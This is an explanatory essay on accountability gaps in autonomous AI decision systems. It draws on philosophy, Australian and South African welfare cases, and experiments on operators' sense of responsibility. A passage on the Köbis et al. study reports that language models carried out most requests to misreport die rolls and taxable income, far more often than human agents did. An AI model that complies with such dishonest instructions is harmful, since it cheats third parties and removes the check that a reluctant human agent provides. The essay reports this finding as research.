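# Perceived Lack of Accountability and the Value of Autonomous AI Decision Systems

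## The argument and the terms it uses

An autonomous decision system is an AI system that makes and carries out decisions without a person approving each one. A lender can use one to grant or refuse loans, a welfare agency to settle claims, and an army to fire at incoming missiles. Organisations that adopt these systems usually hope to decide faster, more consistently or more accurately than people do. Critics argue that the people involved stop feeling answerable for the results, or stop being answerable for them, and that this loss of accountability can cancel out the benefits.

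The philosophers Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, describe a case that isolates the issue. A government plans a law under which people of modest means can apply for financial aid. It can hire caseworkers to judge the applications or install an AI system that decides them alone. The two options are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of error. Either way, some applicants will not get money the law entitles them to.

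If a caseworker turns down one of those applicants, she can ask for the reasons, and if they are bad she can complain to a supervisor, who can reverse the decision and reprimand the caseworker. If the system turns her down, nobody in the office made the decision she wants to contest. Mainz and colleagues grant that it seems natural to choose the caseworkers on this ground, but they go on to argue that the government also has some reason to prefer the system, since it is bad for a person to be responsible for a wrong. A reader's preference for the caseworkers cannot rest on accuracy, because the example makes them and the system equally accurate.

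Real governments face the same choice under messier conditions. Since late 2025 Australia has used an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to decide how much home-care funding older people receive, based on assessments that humans carry out. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how assessment answers led to funding levels. The investigation did not test whether the results were correct, so its criticism does not depend on the tool's accuracy.

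The department defended standardisation as a way to share limited money consistently and equitably. Reviewers had varied or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92, according to Aged Care Guide. These figures are not an error rate, because people who expect to win are more likely to ask for a review. In late November, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

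*Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, which means that it follows fixed instructions and does not learn. Mainz and colleagues count such programs as AI systems, but fixed rules do not prevent a department from explaining a result. Claimants who could not find out how the tool had scored them were limited by what the department had chosen to publish.

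### Four premises

The argument against autonomous decision systems has four steps.

1. When an AI system decides by itself, the people who build, buy and supervise it stand further from the outcomes.
2. That distance makes those people feel less accountable, or makes them less accountable in fact.
3. Accountability produces goods: people take care beforehand, they correct mistakes afterwards, and those whom the mistakes harmed get redress.
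4. In some uses, the loss of these goods outweighs what the system gains in speed or accuracy.

In those uses, the system is therefore worth less than the human process it replaced, even if it is faster and more accurate on every test.

Whether autonomy puts people at a distance depends on how offices, hospitals and armies run their systems. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system while it works. The relevant evidence is what she can see, how long she has to react, and how often she steps in.

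The claim that distance lowers accountability could mean that people feel less accountable or that they are less accountable, and each needs separate proof. Experimenters can study feelings by varying how much a machine decides and asking participants how responsible they feel. Deciding whether anyone is in fact accountable requires philosophical argument about control and knowledge, as well as local law. An operator who no longer feels answerable may check less carefully, but a claimant's compensation depends on whether a court or an agency can make somebody pay, whatever the operator feels. An experiment on feelings therefore cannot show that victims will go without redress, nor does a gap in the liability rules show that operators have grown careless.

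Mainz and colleagues list several reasons for wanting to know who is responsible for a bad decision. We may need to punish someone, avoid the next error, compensate the victim, or explain to the victim what went wrong. The claim about avoiding errors has some experimental support. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 2000 study in which the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made participants in computerised flight simulations justify their strategies and results. Participants under more pressure to justify themselves were less likely to make errors by following the automation, and they performed better overall. Because a person was still flying, the study is weaker evidence about systems that act without a human operator. With those systems, any extra care has to come earlier, from the developer (the organisation that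 builds the system) or the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use).

The last premise is a comparison that must be made case by case. Speed can matter a great deal to people who are waiting. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were in the queue for an aged-care assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the ANAO. A tool that only scores completed assessments might not shorten that queue. The premise covers only some uses, so one beneficial system does not refute it, and one scandal does not establish it for every office that automates.

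### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

A person is accountable for a decision when others can require her to explain it and can make her face consequences for it. She is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame her for it, usually because she had control and knew what she was doing. She is liable when she has a duty to pay for a harm or repair it, even if she does not deserve blame.

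People use "responsible" for all of these, but someone can easily be responsible in one sense and not in another. The head of a benefits agency may have to explain to parliament why an application was wrongly refused, even though she never saw the file and ran the agency well. A caseworker who buries an application out of spite deserves blame even if nobody finds out and he never has to explain himself. Liability can also exist without blame. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls Helen Nissenbaum's 1990s proposal that software developers should pay for the harm their products cause even when they have done nothing wrong, much as makers of hazardous materials sometimes must.

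Organisations can be accountable too. In 2020, South Africa introduced automated vetting for its Social Relief of Distress grant, and the High Court later found the system unconstitutional and invalid. The government's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Such a ruling holds a state accountable for its software without deciding whether any official deserves blame.

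*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* makes a similar distinction between accountability frameworks, which organisations build out of rules, incentives and sanctions, and our everyday responsibility practices, which include praise and blame. It argues that the frameworks can provide moral benefits that praise and blame cannot, which is encouraging for anyone who doubts that blame will ever be appropriate for a machine's actions.

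The law professor Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports a similar division from a European Commission study of autonomous vehicles. After a crash, there may be no one to give a public account of the harm, no one to blame for it, or no one to pay damages. A government could solve the payment problem with an insurance fund, but that would not solve the other two.

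### Perceived and actual lack of accountability

A perceived lack of accountability is the belief that nobody has to answer for a decision. The operator or the person affected by the decision may hold this belief, and either may be wrong.

Cummings gives an example from intensive care, where hospitals use a program called APACHE to estimate when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers recommend it only as a source of advice, but Cummings worries that medical staff could come to feel that the decision to switch off life support was the computer's and not theirs. A doctor who gave the order with that feeling would be more accountable than she felt, because the family, the hospital and a court could all still ask her to justify it.

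People can also believe that someone is accountable when no one is. Suppose that a benefits office prints a caseworker's name at the foot of every letter its AI system sends. Claimants assume that she answers for the decision, and she worries because she assumes so too. But she cannot see why the system refused a claim or change the result, and her managers never hold her or anyone else to account for its errors. The Australian assessors are in a somewhat similar position because they cannot alter the result of the assessment they carry out, though their department does at least have to answer to the Ombudsman.

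Training or a better interface might correct the doctor's mistaken belief, but neither would help the caseworker's claimants. They need someone who has the power to reopen their cases and a duty to explain them.

### How much the machine decides

Cummings describes a range of automation, from programs that only present the relevant data and leave the rest to a person, to systems that make the decision without the operator. Three arrangements along this range have standard names.

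With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, the benefits system can draft a refusal, but a caseworker has to sign it before it applies. Such a system is not an autonomous decision system, however good its drafts are.

A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries worked roughly this way in the Iraq war, when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings notes that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training on a highly complex system.

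When the human is out of the loop, nobody watches the individual decisions, though people may still set the rules, audit samples or hear appeals months later. The Australian tool fits this description for the funding decision, even though a human carries out every assessment. Assessors once had an override function. According to Aged Care Guide, it emerged at a Senate hearing that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the function was removed.

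These labels describe what a person is permitted to do, which may be much more than she does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Cummings also describes, participants monitored gauges while performing a tracking task, with advice from an automated aid. Of 40 participants, 39 made an error by following the aid, although they could have checked its advice against contrary evidence. If an office's caseworkers approve whatever appears on the screen, its system is close to autonomous in practice, even though it officially has a human in the loop. Cummings likewise expects that the more often the APACHE program is right, the more readily overworked staff will treat its advice as the default.

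### From the IBM slide to Matthias's dilemma

The best-known version of the objection is a page of IBM training material dated to 1979, which says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Willison (2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivists could not find a copy. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's own website, still quotes the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The page is poor evidence of company policy in 1979, but its popularity shows that many people find the idea compelling today.

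The argument that a computer must not make decisions because it cannot answer for them skips a step. It assumes that whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it, yet employers answer for decisions their staff make, and a bank could arguably do the same for its software. Goetze, who starts from the same slide in the Blog of the APA, offers a practical reply. A loan applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and take a bad answer to a supervisor or a regulator. If a computer decides, she may get no reasons and may not know whom to petition. Goetze adds that better accuracy would not remove the problem, because even the most accurate system can make errors and someone has to be accountable for them.

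In 2004 Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, raised the harder doubt that perhaps no human could fairly be held responsible in the machine's place. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* that we ordinarily hold the operator responsible when a machine works as its maker specified, and the manufacturer when it does not. Machines that learn upset this division because they change their own behaviour after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a considerable sum of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn from the building's traffic. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system causes harm and, because of its autonomy, nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers still dispute whether such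 gaps exist.

If they do, society faces a dilemma. It can keep using learning machines and accept harms that no one answers for, or it can give the machines up and, as Danaher restates the choice, lose their conveniences. Matthias called giving up the machines unrealistic and concluded that moral practice and legislation would have to change.

Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having a person check everything the machine does. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. If an expert could verify every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. This argument is convincing when a machine does the work of people who are unavailable, but much less so for a benefits office, which could hire caseworkers and may automate mainly to save time and money. Human checks would make the office's system slower and more expensive,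 but not pointless.

Matthias worried mainly about justice, and specifically about blaming people for machines they could not control. Danaher reads the dilemma as a trade-off between responsibility and efficiency, which is the trade-off in the argument's last premise. Judging it also requires knowing how much accountability there was before the machine arrived. Nearly two decades after his paper, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that our societies had already "sleepwalked into a responsibility gap" much bigger than the one AI creates. If he is right, the fair comparison for an autonomous benefits system is with actual caseworkers, some of whom have never had to explain a refusal.

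## How automation weakens operators' sense of responsibility

A caseworker may feel uneasy about signing a refusal even if she never has to explain it. In 2006 Cummings suggested that such unease could fade once a computer stands between a person and the effects of her decision. She called the interface or process a "moral buffer" because it lets people distance themselves from what they do. Her main examples were weapons and medical equipment, but other writers have since applied the idea more widely. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that psychologists who act on AI recommendations may stop feeling that the decisions are theirs, although they remain legally accountable for them.

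### The moral buffer

Part of the buffer is physical distance. When Cummings wrote, American forces in Iraq had recently used missiles with a range of over 1,000 miles, and she thought it likely that people who fire from so far away feel less accountable. She drew on the military historian and psychologist Dave Grossman, who holds that soldiers are less reluctant to kill the further they are from the enemy. Grossman reports significant numbers of refusals to kill in hand-to-hand combat and virtually none among soldiers who fire from long range.

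People can also be emotionally distant from those they harm. Grossman mentions soldiers who regard the enemy as less than human, and soldiers who see the enemy only on a video screen or through a thermal sight. Cummings considers screens the main concern for interface designers. She criticises a military planning tool that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, because this could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. She accepts that planners are under stress, but thinks making the task more fun is the wrong way to relieve it.

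An operator who sees the consequences clearly may still feel that the decision belongs to the computer. If a program has usually been right, operators may come to see it as a legitimate authority. They may even think of it as an agent with a will of its own, especially when it acts without them and gives them little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight software. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors despite their technical training.

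Cummings's last mechanism is social loafing, in which people in a group tend to feel less responsible for a task because they share it. She suggests that the computer becomes one more member of the group, so people can pass some of their responsibility to it. She calls this likely but says that researchers did not yet understand it well. She tentatively advises involving as few people as possible in each decision. If she is right, adding a second reviewer could make the first feel less responsible.

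These explanations lead to different expectations about a benefits office. If distance matters most, new software would change little, because caseworkers who refuse claims by letter are already far from the claimants. If authority matters most, staff should feel less responsible as the software builds up a record of being right. If people share responsibility with a computer as they do with colleagues, even a mediocre program should make staff feel somewhat less responsible.

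### What carries over from Milgram's experiments

Cummings cites experiments by the psychologist Stanley Milgram to show how much distance can matter. In the early 1960s, Milgram told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes on a memory test. The shocks were fake, and the victim was working with Milgram. According to Cummings, 70% of the volunteers refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% did when he was in a remote place.

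In Milgram's own results, the 70% refusal rate comes from a version in which volunteers had to hold the victim's hand on a shock plate. About 60% refused when he was only in the same room. Refusing meant stopping before the strongest shock, so people who refused had usually given many weaker ones. Closeness clearly made people more likely to refuse, but sight alone had a smaller effect than Cummings's figures suggest.

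These results apply only partly to software. Milgram recorded what people did, which does not establish how responsible they felt. People who obeyed a scientist standing in the room might not defer to a screen. The volunteers also worked the switches themselves. In a less famous version of the experiment, which is closer to using an autonomous decision system, someone else worked the switches while the volunteer helped with the memory test, and 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. But as far as the volunteers knew, the person at the switches could have refused, which a program without suitable safeguards will not do.

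The comparison also fits some uses of automation better than others. A soldier who once had to approach a target but can now strike it from a control room has moved from Milgram's near condition to his remote one. A caseworker who decided cases from paper files was already in the remote condition before automation.

### Overseeing a drone with fewer choices

Recent experiments with software test the effect on responsibility more directly. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each one, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm signaled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

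A simulated AI system greyed out some of the actions as unsafe. One group of participants could choose from all six actions, and the other groups from four, two or one. After the last flight, everyone rated how morally responsible they were, and how responsible the AI system and its developer were.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also saw themselves as less of a cause of the crash and felt they had known less. Participants with two actions did not differ significantly from those with four or six. Felt responsibility therefore fell when participants could no longer choose between actions, rather than gradually as the system removed options.

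The experiment only weakly supports the idea that people pass their responsibility on to the machine. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that ratings of the AI system did not differ either, but their detailed results show a difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

The group with one action also made the most accurate and fastest decisions over the first nine flights. Having two actions instead of six brought no significant improvement. The simulated AI was always accurate during those flights, so participants with one available action only had to press the one button that worked. Their high score therefore reflects the system's accuracy and is weak evidence of how much care they took, although Faas and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between safety and responsibility. If the system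 had sometimes left these participants only a dangerous action, they would have had to reject it, and participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Faas and colleagues made every action in the tenth flight lead to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one failure before they rated their responsibility. The participants with one action who felt less responsible for that crash were arguably right, since they had not chosen the action and could not have prevented the crash. Participants with six actions could not have prevented it either, yet they felt more responsible. Having a choice made people feel responsible even when every option was bad, and a company could exploit this by giving its operators choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

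The task was a simulation with no real consequences, and the participants were not expert drone operators. A professional might feel responsible for a crash because it is her job to prevent one, even if she has few buttons to press.

### Experiments on the sense of agency

Psychologists use the term sense of agency for the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. They can ask people whether they felt in control or caused an outcome, but people may give the answer that makes them look good. Many researchers therefore add an indirect measure called intentional binding, which relies on the fact that people tend to perceive the time between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. Researchers take a shortened estimate as a sign that the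 participant felt, without reflecting on it, that she had caused the tone.

In a 2012 flight simulation, Bruno Berberian and colleagues found that binding weakened as the level of automation rose. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, looked for the same effect in moral decisions. Their participants, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, played drone operators on a simulated battlefield. In the difficult trials, an enemy left alone would kill five allied soldiers, while an attack carried a 10% to 50% chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies.

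The cadets worked with three levels of computer support. At the lowest level, the computer marked the area around the enemy where allies were at risk. At the middle level, it also showed the size of the risk on a coloured scale. At the highest level, it recommended for or against an attack, depending on which option had the lower expected losses. For example, if an attack had a 20% chance of killing 20 allies, the expected loss was four, fewer than the five who would die without an attack, so the computer recommended attacking.

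After each level of support, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating fell from 84 at the lowest level to 72 at the middle level and 59 at the highest. Both higher levels differed significantly from the lowest, but not from each other. Intentional binding, however, did not change with the level of support. It was weaker in the difficult trials than in the easy ones, the opposite of what Salatino and colleagues had predicted.

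The same researchers found a much smaller drop when they tested 36 cadets and officers with and without AI advice. In Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, participants rated their responsibility after seeing the outcome of each decision. The average rating was 75 without advice and 69 with it. It was 73 when participants had fifteen seconds to decide and 71 when they had four. These differences are small on a scale that spans 200 points, and the average participant felt clearly responsible in every condition.

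The null result on binding could mean that the cadets' feeling of agency was intact and only their considered judgement had shifted, or that binding is a poor measure of agency when one partner is a machine. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* supports the second explanation, because it found that binding tracked the sense of agency in pairs of people but not in human-computer pairs.

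Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) separated feeling from judgement more sharply in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. They used an ordinary program, not an AI system. In their main experiment, they analysed data from 47 participants who played a simple game in which a character moved left or right to win or lose points. In one version, participants pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke the chosen direction aloud, and the character moved that way. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

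In both versions, binding occurred between the key press and the computer's voice but not between the voice and the character's movement. The specificity of the instruction did not affect binding. By this indirect measure, participants felt that they had made the computer respond, but not that they had produced the final result. In their considered judgements, however, those who had chosen a direction mostly said that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they had not.

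The participants' judgements were sensible, since pressing a space bar gives no control over a random choice. People can also lack a feeling of control over the final result when they direct a person instead of a computer. An earlier experiment by Roland Pfister and colleagues, which Didion and colleagues took as their model, paired a human leader with a human follower, and the leader showed no binding for the result of the follower's action. A manager who delegates to software may feel detached from the outcome, but she might well feel the same about work she delegates to her staff.

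### Vague instructions and dishonesty

Someone who stands to gain from cheating can benefit from being able to say that the machine chose the details. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*). The experiments had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025).

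In their basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
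|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered the result of each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

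In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a program used it, and they were honest at almost the same rates as the people who had to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's desire to see themselves as honest and to have others see them that way. Most people will forgo some money to protect that image. A participant who writes rules has to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report six when the die shows one. A participant who uses the dial turns it towards profit, and the program works out which rolls to change. She gets the extra money without asking for a false report, and if someone challenges her, or she questions herself, she can say that she only set a goal. Choosing examples falls in between, because the participant picks a pattern of cheating but does not spell it out.

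The researchers' measure of honesty may exaggerate the differences. Only one of the dial's seven settings, full accuracy, counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial one notch away from it counted as a partial cheat. Participants might also have taken a setting labelled "maximize profit" as permission to cheat. Köbis and colleagues partly checked both points. The main results held when they measured how far the reports exceeded the rolls, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to how strongly the program should prioritise profit. Participants could still have thought that any available setting was allowed, in which case the result would partly reflect permission and not only deniability.

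The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. Their experiments therefore show what people did when the instructions were vague. A plausible explanation is that participants felt less guilty or less responsible, but the study did not confirm this.

In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines for more of it. In a later, more realistic task, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare about 83% of the income and human agents about 85%, a small but statistically significant difference. Delegation seems to encourage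 some dishonesty whether the agent is a human or a machine, and the way people instruct a machine can add much more.

Machines and people differed much more in how they responded. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the exact rates may be out of date. Still, a human subordinate who would have to live with a dishonest act sometimes refuses to commit it, and the results suggest that an organisation that replaces her with a program may lose that check, regardless of how the person in charge feels.

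Some people may even seek out a moral buffer. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less than other participants and tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI. Participants chose whether to involve the AI, so the result does not establish that it made them less generous. People who already meant to keep the money may have wanted to share responsibility for the decision. That would still be a problem for an organisation whose managers can decide what to automate.

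### Feeling less responsible and acting less carefully

An operator who feels less responsible might still work as carefully as before, out of habit or professional pride. To show that automation does harm by weakening operators' sense of responsibility, researchers would have to find that people who feel less responsible also check less or make worse decisions.

Salatino and colleagues measured both feelings and decisions in their 2023 experiment. They had predicted that cadets with more support would attack more often, but the level of support had no significant effect on the share of attacks. The cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94% of trials at the lowest level of support, 93% at the middle level and 96% at the highest. Only the difference between the middle and highest levels was significant. So the cadets felt least responsible at the highest level of support,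 where they chose at least as well as at the other levels. In the 2025 experiment, Salatino and colleagues report an effect on attacks only for the type of situation, not for AI advice or time pressure.

These null results have limits. With about thirty participants, a modest change in behaviour could easily go unnoticed. As in the drone experiment, the recommendations in the 2023 study were also good by the researchers' scoring standard, so a careless cadet who accepted every one would have scored very well. Carelessness does harm when the advice is wrong, and neither that study nor the one by Faas and colleagues tested whether participants who felt less responsible would miss more of a system's errors.

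In their 2000 flight simulations, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick came closer to testing whether a weaker feeling of responsibility makes operators careless. But they varied what participants had to justify, so their results do not establish that link.

People can also follow a machine without feeling any less responsible. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes interviews with participants who had seen an AI model's reasoning about moral decisions. They treated it as a guide to the "correct" answer but did not feel they had given up their agency, and one said that "the authorship was mine". In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants who changed their decisions likewise cited their own reasoning rather than blind faith in the machine. Some of them may have been persuaded by good arguments, which is not a failure of responsibility. But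 if an organisation asks its operators whether they still feel in charge, those who approve whatever the system suggests could also say yes.

An operator's own sense of responsibility also does not determine how responsible others will think she is. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that observers held a human reviewer less responsible as the AI's role grew. However, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that observers held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when her teammate was an AI system rather than another human.

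A person still made every decision in the drone and battlefield experiments, so the results apply less directly to a benefits agency that lets software settle claims alone. At such an agency, the managers who set the software's goals are the people whose sense of responsibility matters. Their position most resembles that of the participants with the dial, few of whom chose full accuracy.

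## How much a supervising human contributes and who gets the blame

An operator who feels less responsible when a machine recommends her decisions may be right that she contributes little. Engineers at Tel Aviv University have developed a way to calculate an operator's contribution, and by their measure it can be very small even when she has the final say. Other people often blame her as if she had contributed a lot.

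### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a human's share in an outcome by how hard it is to predict that outcome from the machine's outputs alone. The human contributes nothing if the outputs always predict the outcome, and everything if they give no information about it. Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility, which is narrower than moral responsibility because it leaves out what the person knew or should have known.

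They measure uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible value of X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human's share is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and the machine end up carrying out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the data the machine collects, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's outputs are known, and the bottom is the total uncertainty. When the machine gives a single recommendation Y and the human makes the final choice X, the formula becomes

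Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Suppose a benefits program recommends granting half of all claims and refusing the other half, and a caseworker follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. Her own decisions also split evenly, so the total uncertainty about each one is 1 bit. Seeing the recommendation lets anyone predict her decision with 95% confidence, which leaves −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Her score is therefore 0.29. A colleague who follows 70% of the recommendations scores about 0.88, and one who follows 99% scores about 0.08.

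The score measures how hard it is to predict a caseworker's decisions from the program's recommendations, not her skill or the share of decisions she changes. The colleague who departs from 30% of the recommendations scores 0.88. A caseworker who ignores the program and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum, because the recommendations do not help predict her decisions. One who does the opposite of every recommendation scores 0, although she changes every result.

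A low score also doesn't prove that someone is approving decisions without thinking. Imagine a caseworker who studies every file without looking at the recommendation and agrees with the program 99% of the time because both judge well. She scores 0.08, the same as a colleague who approves nearly every recommendation. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the human's unique contribution, and hers is small because the program alone would have produced almost the same decisions. But unlike her colleague, she could give her own reasons for each decision. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to find out how they work as well as how often they agree with the program.

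Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and that a human operator can always overrule. They assumed that the operator knows how good the system is, uses it in the best possible way, and judges the seriousness of mistakes as its designers do. If the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, her score falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, her score is close to 0, and she has little reason to overrule it.

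The operator's share rises again if she and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. An operator who thinks hitting a civilian is much worse than the designers assumed should follow the system less, even though it identifies targets better than she does. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, with a system three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raised her share from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%.

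In the model it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the model ignores time. Time mattered a great deal to the Patriot crews, who had ten seconds to use their veto. The model also assumes that the system and its surroundings behave stably enough for someone to estimate the probabilities. And because the score is an average over many decisions, it does not show who caused a single wrongful refusal. A caseworker with a score of 0.08 may have overruled a correct recommendation in the case that went to court.

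### Measured and felt contribution

People do not always make the best use of machines. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's ideal scores with what people did and felt. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to accept or reject items by the height of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green signal showed an automatic classifier's verdict.

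The researchers set the overlap so that half the students could expect to sort about 69% of the items correctly by eye, and the other half about 87%. Every student worked with two classifiers, one 69% accurate and the other 87% accurate. Afterwards the students rated how much they had relied on the classifier, and the researchers converted these answers into a 1-to-7 rating of the students' own contribution.

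| Student's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Score with ideal use | Measured score | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' feelings matched their behaviour quite well, as the groups that contributed more also felt they had. The drone operators to whom Faas and colleagues gave only one possible action also fit this pattern, since they would score close to 0.

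The gap between ideal and measured scores was largest among the weaker inspectors with the better classifier. They contributed almost four times as much as they should have, which made their results worse than if they had copied the signal every time. An organisation that wants its staff to have more influence over a very accurate system may therefore have to accept more mistakes, unless the staff have information that the system lacks.

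The ratings measure reliance, not guilt or duty, so a student's report that she mostly followed the signal leaves open whether anyone could fairly blame her for a defective item. The experiment shows that people can roughly judge their own influence, at least in a simple task with immediate feedback, which a caseworker may never get.

Observers seem to be somewhat worse at judging how much the human contributes. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2020), Douer and Meyer repeated the task with 30 pairs of students, all with the weaker ability to see defects. One student in each pair inspected while the other sat behind and watched. The inspectors rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor classifier and 2.5 with the good one. The observers' ratings of the same inspectors fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. The observers noticed that the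 better classifier left the inspector with less to do, but they adjusted their ratings for this less than the inspectors did.

### A false alarm in a dairy

The same gap appeared in a real workplace, an Israeli cheese factory described in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019). Sensors alert the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor on one of the 30 containers breaks and reports that the container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator trusts the alert, the detergent ruins the milk.

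The operator can climb up to the container and look, but this takes about 15 minutes and costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production. Ruining the milk in a container costs 5,040 shekels on average. More than 99.9% of alerts are correct, while operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes there is still milk inside, he has only about a 0.2% chance of being right. Flushing therefore has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is to flush at every alert, which gives the operator a ResQu score of 0.

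The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and destroyed 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the man in the story had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another story, the operator suspected a false alert and went to check, but the container really was empty. Most of the five thought he had acted correctly, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker, who had all blamed the operator in the first story, also held this one responsible for the delay.

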